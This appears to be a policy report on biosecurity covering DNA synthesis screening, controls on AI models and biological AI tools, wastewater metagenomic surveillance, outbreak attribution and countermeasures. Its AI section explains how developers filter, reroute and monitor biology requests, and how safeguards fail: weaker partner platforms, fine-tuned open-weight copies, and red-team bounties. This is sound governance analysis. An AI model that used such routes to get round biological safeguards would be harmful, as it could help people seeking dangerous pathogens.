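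Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes NSTM-6, expects it to add greatly to the workload of university biosafety staff too, according to 王.

DNA orders can reveal an unpublished discovery or a company's next drug, so a thief could learn a lot from the screening records that suppliers will now have to keep for at least eight years. S. 3741 would exempt customer information that suppliers submit to the government from public records requests, but it would not protect the data on suppliers' own computers. A shared credential would let researchers prove their identity once for every supplier. This would save time and might help reveal suspicious patterns across suppliers, but it would also put more sensitive data in one place. The government should settle how to protect that data before making any such system compulsory.

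The benefit is harder to measure because it depends on how likely screening is to prevent a pandemic, which nobody knows. Studies by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe found that mandatory screening would pay for itself. IFP gives the British estimate as £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent, or a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. If the true benefit were less than about two-sevenths of the estimate, screening would cost more than it saved. Screening is still a good bargain as long as checks on ordinary orders stay quick, because the worst case is a modest annual bill and the harm it might prevent is enormous.

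### What success would look like

Sentinel Bio and the Institute for Progress have published four targets for 2030:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers screen both orders and customers.
- 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.
- Attackers cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

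A simple calculation shows how the first two work together. Suppose a malicious buyer picks a supplier at random, and nine in ten suppliers that screen would catch the order. The last column assumes that after each refusal, half of the refused buyers try again and the rest give up or face arrest.

| Suppliers that screen | Succeed if everyone tries once | Succeed if half try again after each refusal |
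|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Meeting both targets would stop a little over half of these buyers, a large improvement on the first row. Reports to the police matter as much as refusals, because they can stop people from trying again. A fuller model from IFP also includes people whom screening deters from ordering at all. In that model, patchy screening brings little benefit, but the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

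IFP's comparison with car theft is less convincing. IFP points out that theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars carried a hidden tracking device. But a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, whereas someone seeking dangerous DNA may need only one successful purchase.

The third target conflicts with NSTM-6. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use them to infer which suppliers do not. The new policy requires such a list so that grantees know where they may buy. A supplier missing from the list may still screen, so attackers could not be certain which suppliers to use. A law covering every supplier would largely remove the conflict, because attackers would have to assume that any American company might catch them.

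Even if every supplier of gene-length DNA in the United States, China and the European Union screened, coverage would be 69%, short of 80%. The United States has about 25% of the world's suppliers, China 33% and the European Union 11%. The rest of the coverage would have to come from voluntary screening or from laws elsewhere. Without China, the figure would be 36%.

Governments can measure progress towards the second target by sending suppliers realistic test orders, as NIST is supposed to do. They can measure progress towards the fourth by recording how long honest customers wait. Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening for years, acknowledge that it may become less robust than they had hoped as technology changes, and say they would then give it a lower priority. Sentinel Bio has already started a second programme, on live pathogens, contract research companies and automated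 laboratories.

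## Can access to AI models and biological data be limited?

A DNA supplier learns about a project only when someone places an order, but an AI company may see signs of it weeks earlier, when a user asks which method to choose or why an experiment failed. A few software companies therefore now decide who gets help with which biology, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. Biosafety committees and export officials used to make these decisions. European law now requires some of these controls, and California requires a little, but neither does much about specialised biological tools. Once anyone can download a model, its developer has almost no control over its use.

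### What developers do

Developers of leading models test what a new model can do in biology before they release it, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the testers. This is sensible, because a test with the filters on can't show how much help the model would give if they failed.

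When the model is in use, separate software checks requests and can block those that look hazardous or pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 describes safeguards that send some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic has also decided to withhold protein design in its most capable model from general users. This is a form of *managed access*, in which the riskier functions of a model or dataset are available only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

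Sending flagged questions to a weaker model and vetting researchers can both reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose users ask a million biology questions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a filter catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless questions a day. Refusing them all would make the model much less useful to students and scientists, but a weaker model could probably answer many of them well enough. Vetted researchers could use a looser filter, which would help because their ordinary work is the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

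Companies also monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring designed for chatbots will not be enough for agents, because warning signs may be spread across the programs an agent runs, the code it writes and the data it opens. Monitoring also reveals little about motive. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic described the people in its September misuse report as "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm.

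Safeguards vary widely between AI models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten major developers. Their refusal rates for dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Many of the models that refused least were old or small, so they may have been less able to provide harmful information. Still, a company's safeguards protect the public only from misuse of its own models.

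### Which duties are law

The Congressional Research Service reported on 16 November that Congress had passed no law creating broad authority over AI or its use in biology. The two White House policies of 2026 do little to fill that gap. The July research policy exempts most purely computational work from its ban, and the November DNA policy imposes duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers.

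American developers therefore mostly follow their own frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI published one that covers biological risks. The company also offers up to $50,000 to outsiders who find serious weaknesses in its biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a public agency.

SecureBio sees a weakness of the voluntary system in how Anthropic handled Mythos, a model whose main danger was hacking. Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access so they could repair their defences, but SecureBio thinks this worked "only because a single company chose to act responsibly". When Anthropic released Fable to the public two months later, officials had to raise their concerns about its safeguards informally.

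California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers choose their own safeguards, so one that publishes a weak plan and follows it can still comply.

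The European Union's AI Act goes further still by requiring providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to assess and reduce the risks their models create. A general-purpose model normally falls into this class if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. An accompanying Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies following the Code must consider four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU* lists some of the suggested precautions, such as staged access, user vetting and limits on publishing a model's parameters.

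Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must still meet their duties under the Act. They may do so in other ways, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, get access to models, order recalls and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

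| Measure | US federal law | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for biological risk | Voluntary | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it | Required for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Blocking or rerouting risky requests | Voluntary | Depends on the company's plan | The company must reduce the risk but can choose how |
| Vetting users | Voluntary | Depends on the company's plan | One accepted way to reduce the risk |
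| Reporting serious incidents | Voluntary | Required | Required for the most capable general-purpose models |

### No common measure of success

Regulators have no agreed way to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* describes this problem and adds that nobody has settled how safeguards should compare between companies or how much stronger they should become as models improve. It recommends that developers publish results on shared tests for each category of biological risk and report how often their safeguards block harmless questions.

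GovAI also wants separate results for each service that offers a model. Suppose a company's own app blocks 98% of dangerous test questions, while a partner's platform running the same model blocks only 60%. If the app handles 90% of all use, the average is about 94%. But someone who gets a refusal from the app can try the partner's platform, so the 60% is much more important than the average.

GovAI acknowledges that today's evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and don't cover everything around it, such as access controls and monitoring. For a model that is very good at biology, vetting users may be the most important protection, but it is among the least tested. GovAI outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine evaluation results to show which kinds of attacker a service could withstand, but calls the framework preliminary.

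The European rules have similar gaps. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. A study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. The Commission has hired a consortium to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). The Commission seems to have gained its powers before it had a settled way to judge biological safeguards, which will make all but the most obvious failures hard to penalise.

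### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on requests passing through a service that the developer controls. An open-weight model can run on the user's own computer, where the developer cannot watch for misuse, improve a filter or close an account. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model after release, because people can copy it indefinitely. Licence terms that forbid misuse are hard to enforce. Users can also weaken the built-in safeguards by accident when they modify a model for ordinary purposes. Those safeguards tend to be weak from the start. In SecureBio's comparison, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions.

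Supporters of open release answer that the added risk may be small, because it should be measured against what people could already get from textbooks, search engines and earlier open models. A new model that is no better than one already on thousands of computers adds almost no risk. The 2025 laboratory trial gives this view some support, although it could not rule out a moderate effect. Open models also benefit laboratories, which can adapt them cheaply, keep unpublished data on their own machines and repeat an old analysis with exactly the same version.

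This reply is strong for a model that only matches its predecessors, but weak for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of releases could each look harmless compared with the one before and still add up to a large increase in risk that nobody considered as a whole.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that put the gap at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and they found that it had since narrowed. The gap limits how long safeguards on closed models can delay wider access to a dangerous ability. If it were six months, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model in January could be in a model that anyone can download by July. Developers might be able to update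 DNA screening software in that time, but a government could not build a vaccine factory.

A single country cannot extend that period much, because its citizens can download a model published elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to open up access to a model in stages, with each step depending on demonstrated safety. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a stricter threshold for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model through an online service, because publication is irreversible. But the post rejects keeping all leading models closed permanently.

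Under such a scheme, a developer might first offer a model through its own service, then give copies to vetted institutions, and publish the weights only after further tests. Those tests should include versions that authorised testers have altered, because a modified copy may answer requests that the original refuses. The developer could also wait until DNA suppliers had updated their screening. Scientists would lose some months of full access, which would be worthwhile only if the model is dangerous. The evidence on uplift justifies a higher standard for releasing the weights of the most capable models, but not a general ban on open models.

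### Biological AI tools

Chatbots and agents come from a fairly small number of large companies, but biological AI tools have many more makers, including university laboratories. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones. It classed some of the 57 as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary, puts the potentially dangerous share at 23%. Together, the percentages imply about 13 such tools, eight of them fully open, so the 61.5% figure is based on very few tools. The survey also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how openly it was available, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier ones. BISI adds that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards.

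The EU AI Act does little to limit access to biological AI models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a leading model that predicts and designs proteins. The Act's strictest duties apply only to general-purpose models, defined as those that show "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within biology is enough.

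The Commission's guidelines give two signs that a model is general-purpose: it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and it can generate language. ESM3 was trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations but generates proteins, so it meets only the first. The Commission can designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold as a systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, although the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. California's law would not cover ESM3 either, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about a hundred times as many as ESM3 used.

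How much this matters depends on how dangerous the tools are. Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 could plausibly make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this a subjective judgement and cite other researchers who doubt that current tools add much risk in practice. It is still odd that legal duties can apply to a chatbot partly because it might help someone use a biological tool, while almost none apply to the tool itself.

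Some developers already limit access voluntarily. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which filters for safety. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommend a tiered system for the whole field and argue that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. Greenbaum describes a similar scheme, adapted from banks' customer checks, which would verify a user's institution, screen the tool's output and watch for suspicious behaviour. Under rules like these, a student improving a laundry enzyme might need only an ordinary account, while a team modelling changes in a human virus would have to show that its institution had approved the project.

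### The data behind the tools

Developers can also leave risky data out of a model's training. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA from all the main branches of life but excluded viruses known to infect humans. Anyone can still get the excluded data elsewhere, however. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability, and conclude that filtering the data is not enough by itself.

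Tiered access would restrict the data themselves. Researchers have proposed ranking pathogen data by how much the data would help a model gain dangerous abilities, then applying stricter controls at each higher tier. Most biological data would stay open. The ranking still rests largely on hypotheses, since nobody has shown experimentally which data matter most. Tiered access would also do little about data that people have already copied, so governments should concentrate on new datasets that are expensive to produce. Greenbaum mentions another option, a way of obscuring genomic data meant to keep them useful for studying populations while making dangerous sequences hard to reconstruct in full.

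Controls on data may also last longer than controls on tools, because an AI agent can write software from a published description but cannot easily supply experimental measurements that nobody has released. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published research and open software. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) finds that better coding agents have lowered the barriers to computational biology.

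Hanke and colleagues want a review even earlier, before developers train a biological model. A team can then easily drop a dataset or plan a restricted release. Such changes are harder after months of training, when the team has a finished model, a paper to publish and perhaps a funder who expects both.

Many scientists dislike these proposals, for good reasons. Biology depends on researchers checking one another's results, which is harder when the data or the model is restricted. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, warns that simply restricting access could sacrifice the benefits for research. Chan and colleagues favour stronger safeguards, but want them aimed at capabilities that could cause large-scale harm rather than at everything a biological model can generate.

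The other serious objection to managed access is that it would be unequal. Checks that rely on an institution's reputation will approve a researcher at a famous university in Boston faster than an equally careful one at a small hospital in a poor country. That hospital may be closer to the next outbreak, and may even have supplied the virus samples used to produce the restricted data. Private companies would also decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. Managed access would be fairer with deadlines for decisions, a right of appeal to someone outside the company, and published approval rates by country and type of institution. If public bodies vouched for scientists, one check could serve both AI services and DNA suppliers, though it would raise the same privacy concerns.

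### How to tell whether the controls reduce risk

Developers can count the requests they refuse, but a refusal prevents harm only if the person was dangerous and had no good alternative. A laboratory trial could test safeguards more directly. Researchers would give one group of beginners only the internet, a second group a leading model with its safeguards on, and a third the same model with its safeguards off. All three would work on harmless tasks that the safeguards treated as risky. If the third group clearly did best and the second did no better than the first, the safeguards would have removed the model's extra help. The 2025 trial could not show this because it had no group using a model with its safeguards on.

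To test a data control, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the restricted data and one without, and compare their capabilities. An authorised team would then try to bring the second model up to the first's level using only public sources. If the team succeeded quickly, the restriction would be inconveniencing scientists for little benefit. This test would be fairly cheap for small models, and it would provide much stronger evidence on which to base the proposed tiers.

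Governments would also need to know how long approved scientists wait for access, how many give up, and how soon open models match the restricted abilities of closed ones. If open models kept catching up within a few months, limits on closed models would still be worth having, but mainly as a warning of what everyone could soon download.

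## Can outbreaks be detected and traced early enough?

Controls on models, data and DNA orders affect only the people and products they cover. An outbreak leaves traces in patients and sewage regardless of who caused it, and officials can look for them without knowing who is capable of an attack, so detection remains valuable as capability spreads. In the RAND exercises described by Shenk and colleagues, 119 officials and specialists ranked improved surveillance and early warning as the most urgently needed capability. But current systems are slow, and most look only for microbes already on a list.

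### What failed during COVID-19

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues blame the slow detection of COVID-19 on three assumptions behind the monitoring systems of the time. Planners assumed that a new disease would make people visibly ill before it spread widely, that existing tests would detect it, and that other governments would report it promptly.

The virus that causes COVID-19 had probably circulated in Wuhan for weeks before China reported it on 31 December 2019. By late January it was spreading in several American cities, weeks before health authorities there acted. Emergency departments reported more respiratory illness, but it was flu season and doctors didn't routinely test patients for flu. BioWatch, a federal network of about 600 air samplers, didn't help detect the virus. It monitors the air at fixed sites for releases of known agents, and takes 12 to 36 hours to confirm a threat.

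Testing in the United States then failed too. The only authorised test gave invalid results because of contamination during manufacture, and until late February other laboratories could not use their own tests on patients without emergency authorisation. South Korea, which found its first case on the same day as the United States, had a procedure for approving tests quickly, and its government reported about 20,000 tests a day by mid-February. An earlier alarm would have helped the United States less than it should have, because officials had known about the virus for weeks and still could not find most of the people infected.

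### Clinics, sewage tests and sequencing

Health agencies can look for outbreaks in reports from clinics, or test wastewater for particular microbes with PCR, which detects chosen stretches of genetic material. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen nobody was looking for. Enriched sequencing falls between PCR and metagenomic sequencing, as the laboratory first concentrates material from a chosen list of viruses.

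| Method | What it can find | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and emergency department reports | Unusual numbers of sick people, or a disease doctors test for | After people seek care | Low, since the patients come anyway |
| PCR on wastewater | Listed microbes | For COVID-19, 4 to 7 days before a surge in cases | Lowest for any one microbe |
| Enriched sequencing | A long list of known viruses | Between the other two laboratory methods | Far below untargeted sequencing for a listed virus |
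| Metagenomic sequencing | In principle, anything with genetic material | Usually several days at least | From about $500 a sample |

The $500 per sample comes from a Houston programme described in *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026). At two samples a week, 1,000 sites would cost about $52 million a year. But the price per sample is not a measure of how rare a virus can be and still be detected. Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and only a tiny share from human viruses, so finding a rare virus takes an enormous amount of sequencing.

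In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sewage data from earlier studies with local infection rates to estimate the cost of detecting viruses this way. Detecting a virus like the one behind COVID-19 by the time 1% of people had been infected would cost one site $144,000 or $271,000 a year based on two of the studies, and $11.8 million based on a third. Detecting it at 0.01% would raise the two lower estimates to about $2 million and $7.9 million. Norovirus, which spreads mainly through faeces, would be much cheaper to detect.

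Enrichment cuts the cost at 0.01% to between $69,000 and $287,000. But it may make the system less likely to detect a virus that is not on the list, which is the same weakness that list-based rules have.

Sampling aircraft wastewater is another way to save money. In *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, McLaren (2026) reports that human viruses typically had about 13 times the relative abundance in pooled aircraft waste that they had in Boston's sewage. If one person in 1,000 had COVID-19, finding the virus would take about $75 of sequencing per aircraft sample, compared with $1,000 for city sewage. The comparison relies on four days of samples from one airport. Aircraft samples are a good addition to city samples but a poor replacement, because they come from far fewer people and could miss a rare infection altogether.

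### How delays use up a two-week lead

Suppose a new virus is spreading in a city of one million, and the total number infected doubles every four days. One system can detect the virus once 0.1% of residents, or 1,000 people, have caught it. Another can detect it only after 1%, or 10,000 people, have caught it. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, so the more sensitive system would detect the virus about 13 days earlier.

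That lead shrinks with each day spent waiting for the next sample, analysing it and deciding what to do. The table compares a slow and a fast version of the sensitive system. The seven days for analysis match the fastest time from sampling to notifying a health department that CASPER, an American wastewater sequencing network, had achieved as of March 2026. The other delays are invented.

| Stage | Slow version | Fast version |
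|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next sample | 3.5 days (weekly sampling) | 1.75 days (twice a week) |
| Sample to notification | 7 days | 3 days |
| Notification to decision | 3 days | 1 day |
| Total delay | 13.5 days | 5.75 days |
| Lead remaining | None | About 7.5 days |
| People infected by then | About 10,400 | About 2,700 |

The slow version loses its whole lead, even though its sequencing is ten times as sensitive. The comparison is slightly biased against it, because it assumes that officials respond to the less sensitive system immediately, and clinics have delays too. If the virus spread faster, with infections doubling every two days, the lead would be under seven days, and only the fast version would keep any of it.

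Faster detection and response is therefore worth funding, sometimes more than greater sensitivity. Cutting four days from the total delay halves the number of people infected when the response begins. Doubling the sensitivity of the sequencing has the same effect but requires roughly twice as much sequencing.

SecureBio Detection (2026), which helps run CASPER, thinks it could reduce the seven days to five, or to three with much more money. It has also used AI models to sort the clear-cut cases among suspicious sequences, which cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

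### What operating programmes have achieved

*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER's public data release, which covers 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people. That is about 4% of the American population. CASPER's results follow the same trends as targeted tests and clinical data for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus). This is good evidence that the method works for diseases that are already widespread.

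Wastewater sequencing's sensitivity to rare diseases is less certain. CASPER once found measles in the sewage of more than a million people, apparently from a single case, and by March it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio Detection points out that nobody has counted the cases the network missed. Lungfish (2026), a team that shares sequencing results with health departments, found measles in wastewater in two states before anyone had reported a case. Early warning is therefore possible, but how often to expect it is unknown.

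The CDC also monitors travellers through aircraft wastewater and voluntary nasal swabs. O’Connor (2026), in *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports*, describes a trial that added air samples from the terminals. Influenza turned up in 17.2% of the air samples, and the results rose and fell with national clinical data. The virus that causes COVID-19 turned up in 98.3%, and those results did not correlate significantly with the other measures. Testing only for presence reveals little about a virus that is nearly always there, but it could be very useful for detecting one that should not be there at all.

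England's wastewater programme, PRISM, currently relies on yes-or-no results for common viruses, alongside untargeted sequencing. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) reports that the programme covers about 25 million people and has £3 million for its next phase. UKHSA will add rarer targets, including measles, avian influenza and Lassa fever, and will check the data against other methods before using the data more widely.

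Some British hospitals also use metagenomic sequencing on patients. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* gives the example of investigating fever in travellers returning to the UK. Sequencing patients reveals an outbreak later than sequencing sewage does, because someone must first be ill enough to see a doctor. But unlike sewage sequencing, it links the microbe to a person and an illness.

### Money that arrives after the emergency

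Genomic surveillance coverage in the United States grew during COVID-19 but is now at risk. From 2020 to 2025, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on this surveillance, mostly from emergency funds. Adalja and colleagues report that the money supported about 1,500 sites covering roughly 45% of the population. The budget fell to about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, and the president requested $70 million for 2027.

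The same request covers Biothreat Radar, which CDC says includes metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. IFP wants the government to spend up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system built around it that returns results in one or two days. That amount would exceed the whole surveillance request for 2027. New sequencing at airports would not make up for closing hundreds of city sites, because not every outbreak begins with a traveller.

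A RAND estimate cited in the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* puts the net benefit of the national wastewater system at nearly $1,500 per person, or about $500 billion nationwide, in the first year of another pandemic like COVID-19. Even if the benefit were a tenth of that, one pandemic would repay more than a century of spending at $360 million a year. The estimate depends on officials acting on the warnings. The Brown University Pandemic Center also notes that few studies have rigorously examined the cost-effectiveness of wastewater surveillance.

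The trust fund that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want would also pay for five- to ten-year contracts so that laboratories could keep trained staff between emergencies. Senators Tim Scott and Cory Booker introduced the PREDICT Act in March to expand the wastewater programme through grants. Either approach would be better than another emergency budget, which would come too late to help detect the outbreak.

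### False alarms and alarms nobody has to answer

In 2025, a contractor told US health officials that municipal wastewater contained fragments of the COVID-19 virus and what looked like synthetic material, and that it could not rule out something malicious. Experts took several days to determine that the material was laboratory contamination. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) describes this case and a similar one in 2024, when signs of H5 bird flu in sewage prompted costly investigations. The source turned out to be milk processing plants and water from washing farm vehicles.

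More monitoring will produce more false alarms. A thousand sites sampling twice a week would produce 104,000 samples a year. If only one in 1,000 gave a false alarm, officials would face about two every week. Testing a second sample would rule out many of them but use up more of the time gained by early detection. A separate laboratory would have to run the second test, since one contaminated machine could produce the same false result twice.

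Officials may also fail to act on a real alarm. American health officials have no standard procedure for determining how worried to be about an unfamiliar sequence, who has authority to act or how quickly to act. Adalja and colleagues found that some programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to respond, and that in at least some cases airport data do not routinely reach the nearest city.

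The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommends sorting signals into levels of concern, each with its own set of actions. For example, a detection of Nipah virus in Nashville's sewage would probably be a laboratory error and should lead to a retest, while signs of engineering in a bird flu genome should be sent to experts at once. A low level of concern could trigger inexpensive, reversible steps, such as extra tests at nearby hospitals, before the signal is confirmed. Officials could then act within a day and avoid closing schools because of a contaminated sample.

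Privacy is easier to manage. Untargeted sequencing picks up human DNA, and the results could stigmatise a neighbourhood by revealing, say, how common HIV is there. Sewage from a million people reveals little about any one of them, but samples from a single prison or campus are more sensitive. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose requiring laboratories to remove human sequences and banning uses unrelated to health or biosecurity, including ordinary law enforcement, unless a law expressly allows them. These rules are needed early, because cities that distrust the system can refuse to take part.

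### Finding out who was responsible

Investigators would still have legitimate reasons to use the data for some purposes. *Attribution* means establishing whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. It relies on genetic evidence, the pattern of illness, and police and intelligence work.

Laboratories have habits in how they assemble DNA that leave traces in what they make. In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of engineered *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that biologists use routinely. But such systems can recognise only laboratories in their training data. The laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that covering them would take 10 to 100 times as much data. It is also uncertain whether the method would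 work on a fully AI-generated agent, and it would not work on an unmodified natural microbe, which carries no traces of engineering.

The pattern of illness can reveal that a pathogen was released, even if the pathogen shows no sign of engineering. Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. In 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military site. This was strong evidence of an airborne release, but it came 15 years after the outbreak and could not by itself show whether the release was deliberate.

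Investigators usually have to establish intent and identity from witnesses, communications, purchases and laboratory records. In the anthrax letters case, genetic evidence helped direct them towards Fort Detrick, but the case against Bruce Ivins also relied on his working hours and behaviour. Without early samples or access, a question can remain open indefinitely. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed after more than six years.

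Every kind of evidence about who caused an outbreak becomes weaker as more actors become capable of causing one. For example, a hypothetical genetic test might always match the laboratory responsible and wrongly match 1% of the others. With five equally likely suspects, a match would have about a 96% chance of being right. With 1,000, the test would also match about ten innocent laboratories on average, so any one match would have only about a 9% chance of being right. These illustrative figures assume that the laboratory responsible is among the suspects. If the work took place in an unregistered garage, investigators might have no reference sample from it.

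Deterrence by punishment depends on certainty about who was responsible, because a government that retaliates against the wrong country could start a war. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reply that attribution need not be perfect to deter, since attackers only have to think they might be identified. That is plausible for states, but not for attackers who do not fear punishment. Even where it does not deter, attribution would help prevent a second attack or show which laboratory needs better safety procedures.

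The two tasks can also conflict. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors want to share them widely so that others can develop tests and treatments. Agencies have protocols for settling such disputes, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that no single federal authority oversees these protocols and that staff cuts have removed many of the people who knew how to use them.

### A test of whether the system is good enough

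Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want national standards for coverage and the longest acceptable delay. Unannounced drills could show whether a system meets them. An independent team would add harmless genetic material, unlike anything on the monitoring lists, to samples from randomly chosen sites. The amount would match what a respiratory virus might leave when 0.1% of residents have been infected. The measured delay would run from that simulated level of infection until a named official chose a response.

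A reasonable pass mark would be a decision within six days in nine drills out of ten, which would preserve at least half of the 13-day lead. Sites would have to cover 80% of the population, the share that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for next-day sequencing. False alarms would also need a limit, perhaps one a month reaching senior officials, because a system that reported everything could pass every drill. Health departments could also check the system against natural measles outbreaks by comparing confirmed cases in monitored cities with the sewage data and counting the misses.

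The 2022 US biodefence strategy already set a target for attribution, which is to assess and characterise a threat within a week of getting a suitable sample. Investigators could practise tracing harmless engineered samples from laboratories they have never studied, and the scoring should penalise them for confidently naming the wrong laboratory.

CASPER's record of seven days would be too slow to pass the detection test. Biothreat Radar's planned 24-hour turnaround would leave five days for collecting the sample and deciding what to do.

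## Can vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner air limit the harm?

A health department that detects an outbreak within six days still has to protect people from it. It could use *medical countermeasures*, meaning vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests, which usually work against one pathogen or a few related ones. It could also use respirators, cleaner air and plans to maintain power and food supplies, which work even if nobody has identified the pathogen. All of these measures can help regardless of who caused the outbreak. Unfamiliar pathogens are harder to protect against, and new vaccines in particular do little against them in the first months.

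| Tool | Does it work against an unfamiliar pathogen? | Earliest use | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | Only after someone designs and tests it | Months | Trials, production and delivery |
| Existing drug or related vaccine | Sometimes, within the same virus family | Weeks, in a trial | Nobody knows beforehand whether it works |
| Diagnostic test | Broad tests can recognise a virus family | Days to weeks | Approval and production |
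| Respirators | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne | The same day, if in stock | Stocks, fit and willingness to wear them |
| Ventilation and filters | Yes, if the pathogen is airborne | Days for portable filters, years for buildings | Cost and building design |
| Germicidal light | Usually, if the pathogen is airborne | Months to years | Too few lamps, and their cost |
| Glycol vapours | Probably, for many airborne viruses | Possibly days | Little evidence on long-term safety |
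| Essential-service plans | Yes | The same day, if prepared | Staff who are able and willing to work |

### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 governments backed a British proposal, the *100 Days Mission*, to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, defines the goal for vaccines as having them authorised for emergency use and ready to be produced at scale (*100 Days Mission Implementation Report*, 2026). Mass vaccination would therefore begin only around day 100, and most people would wait longer for a dose.

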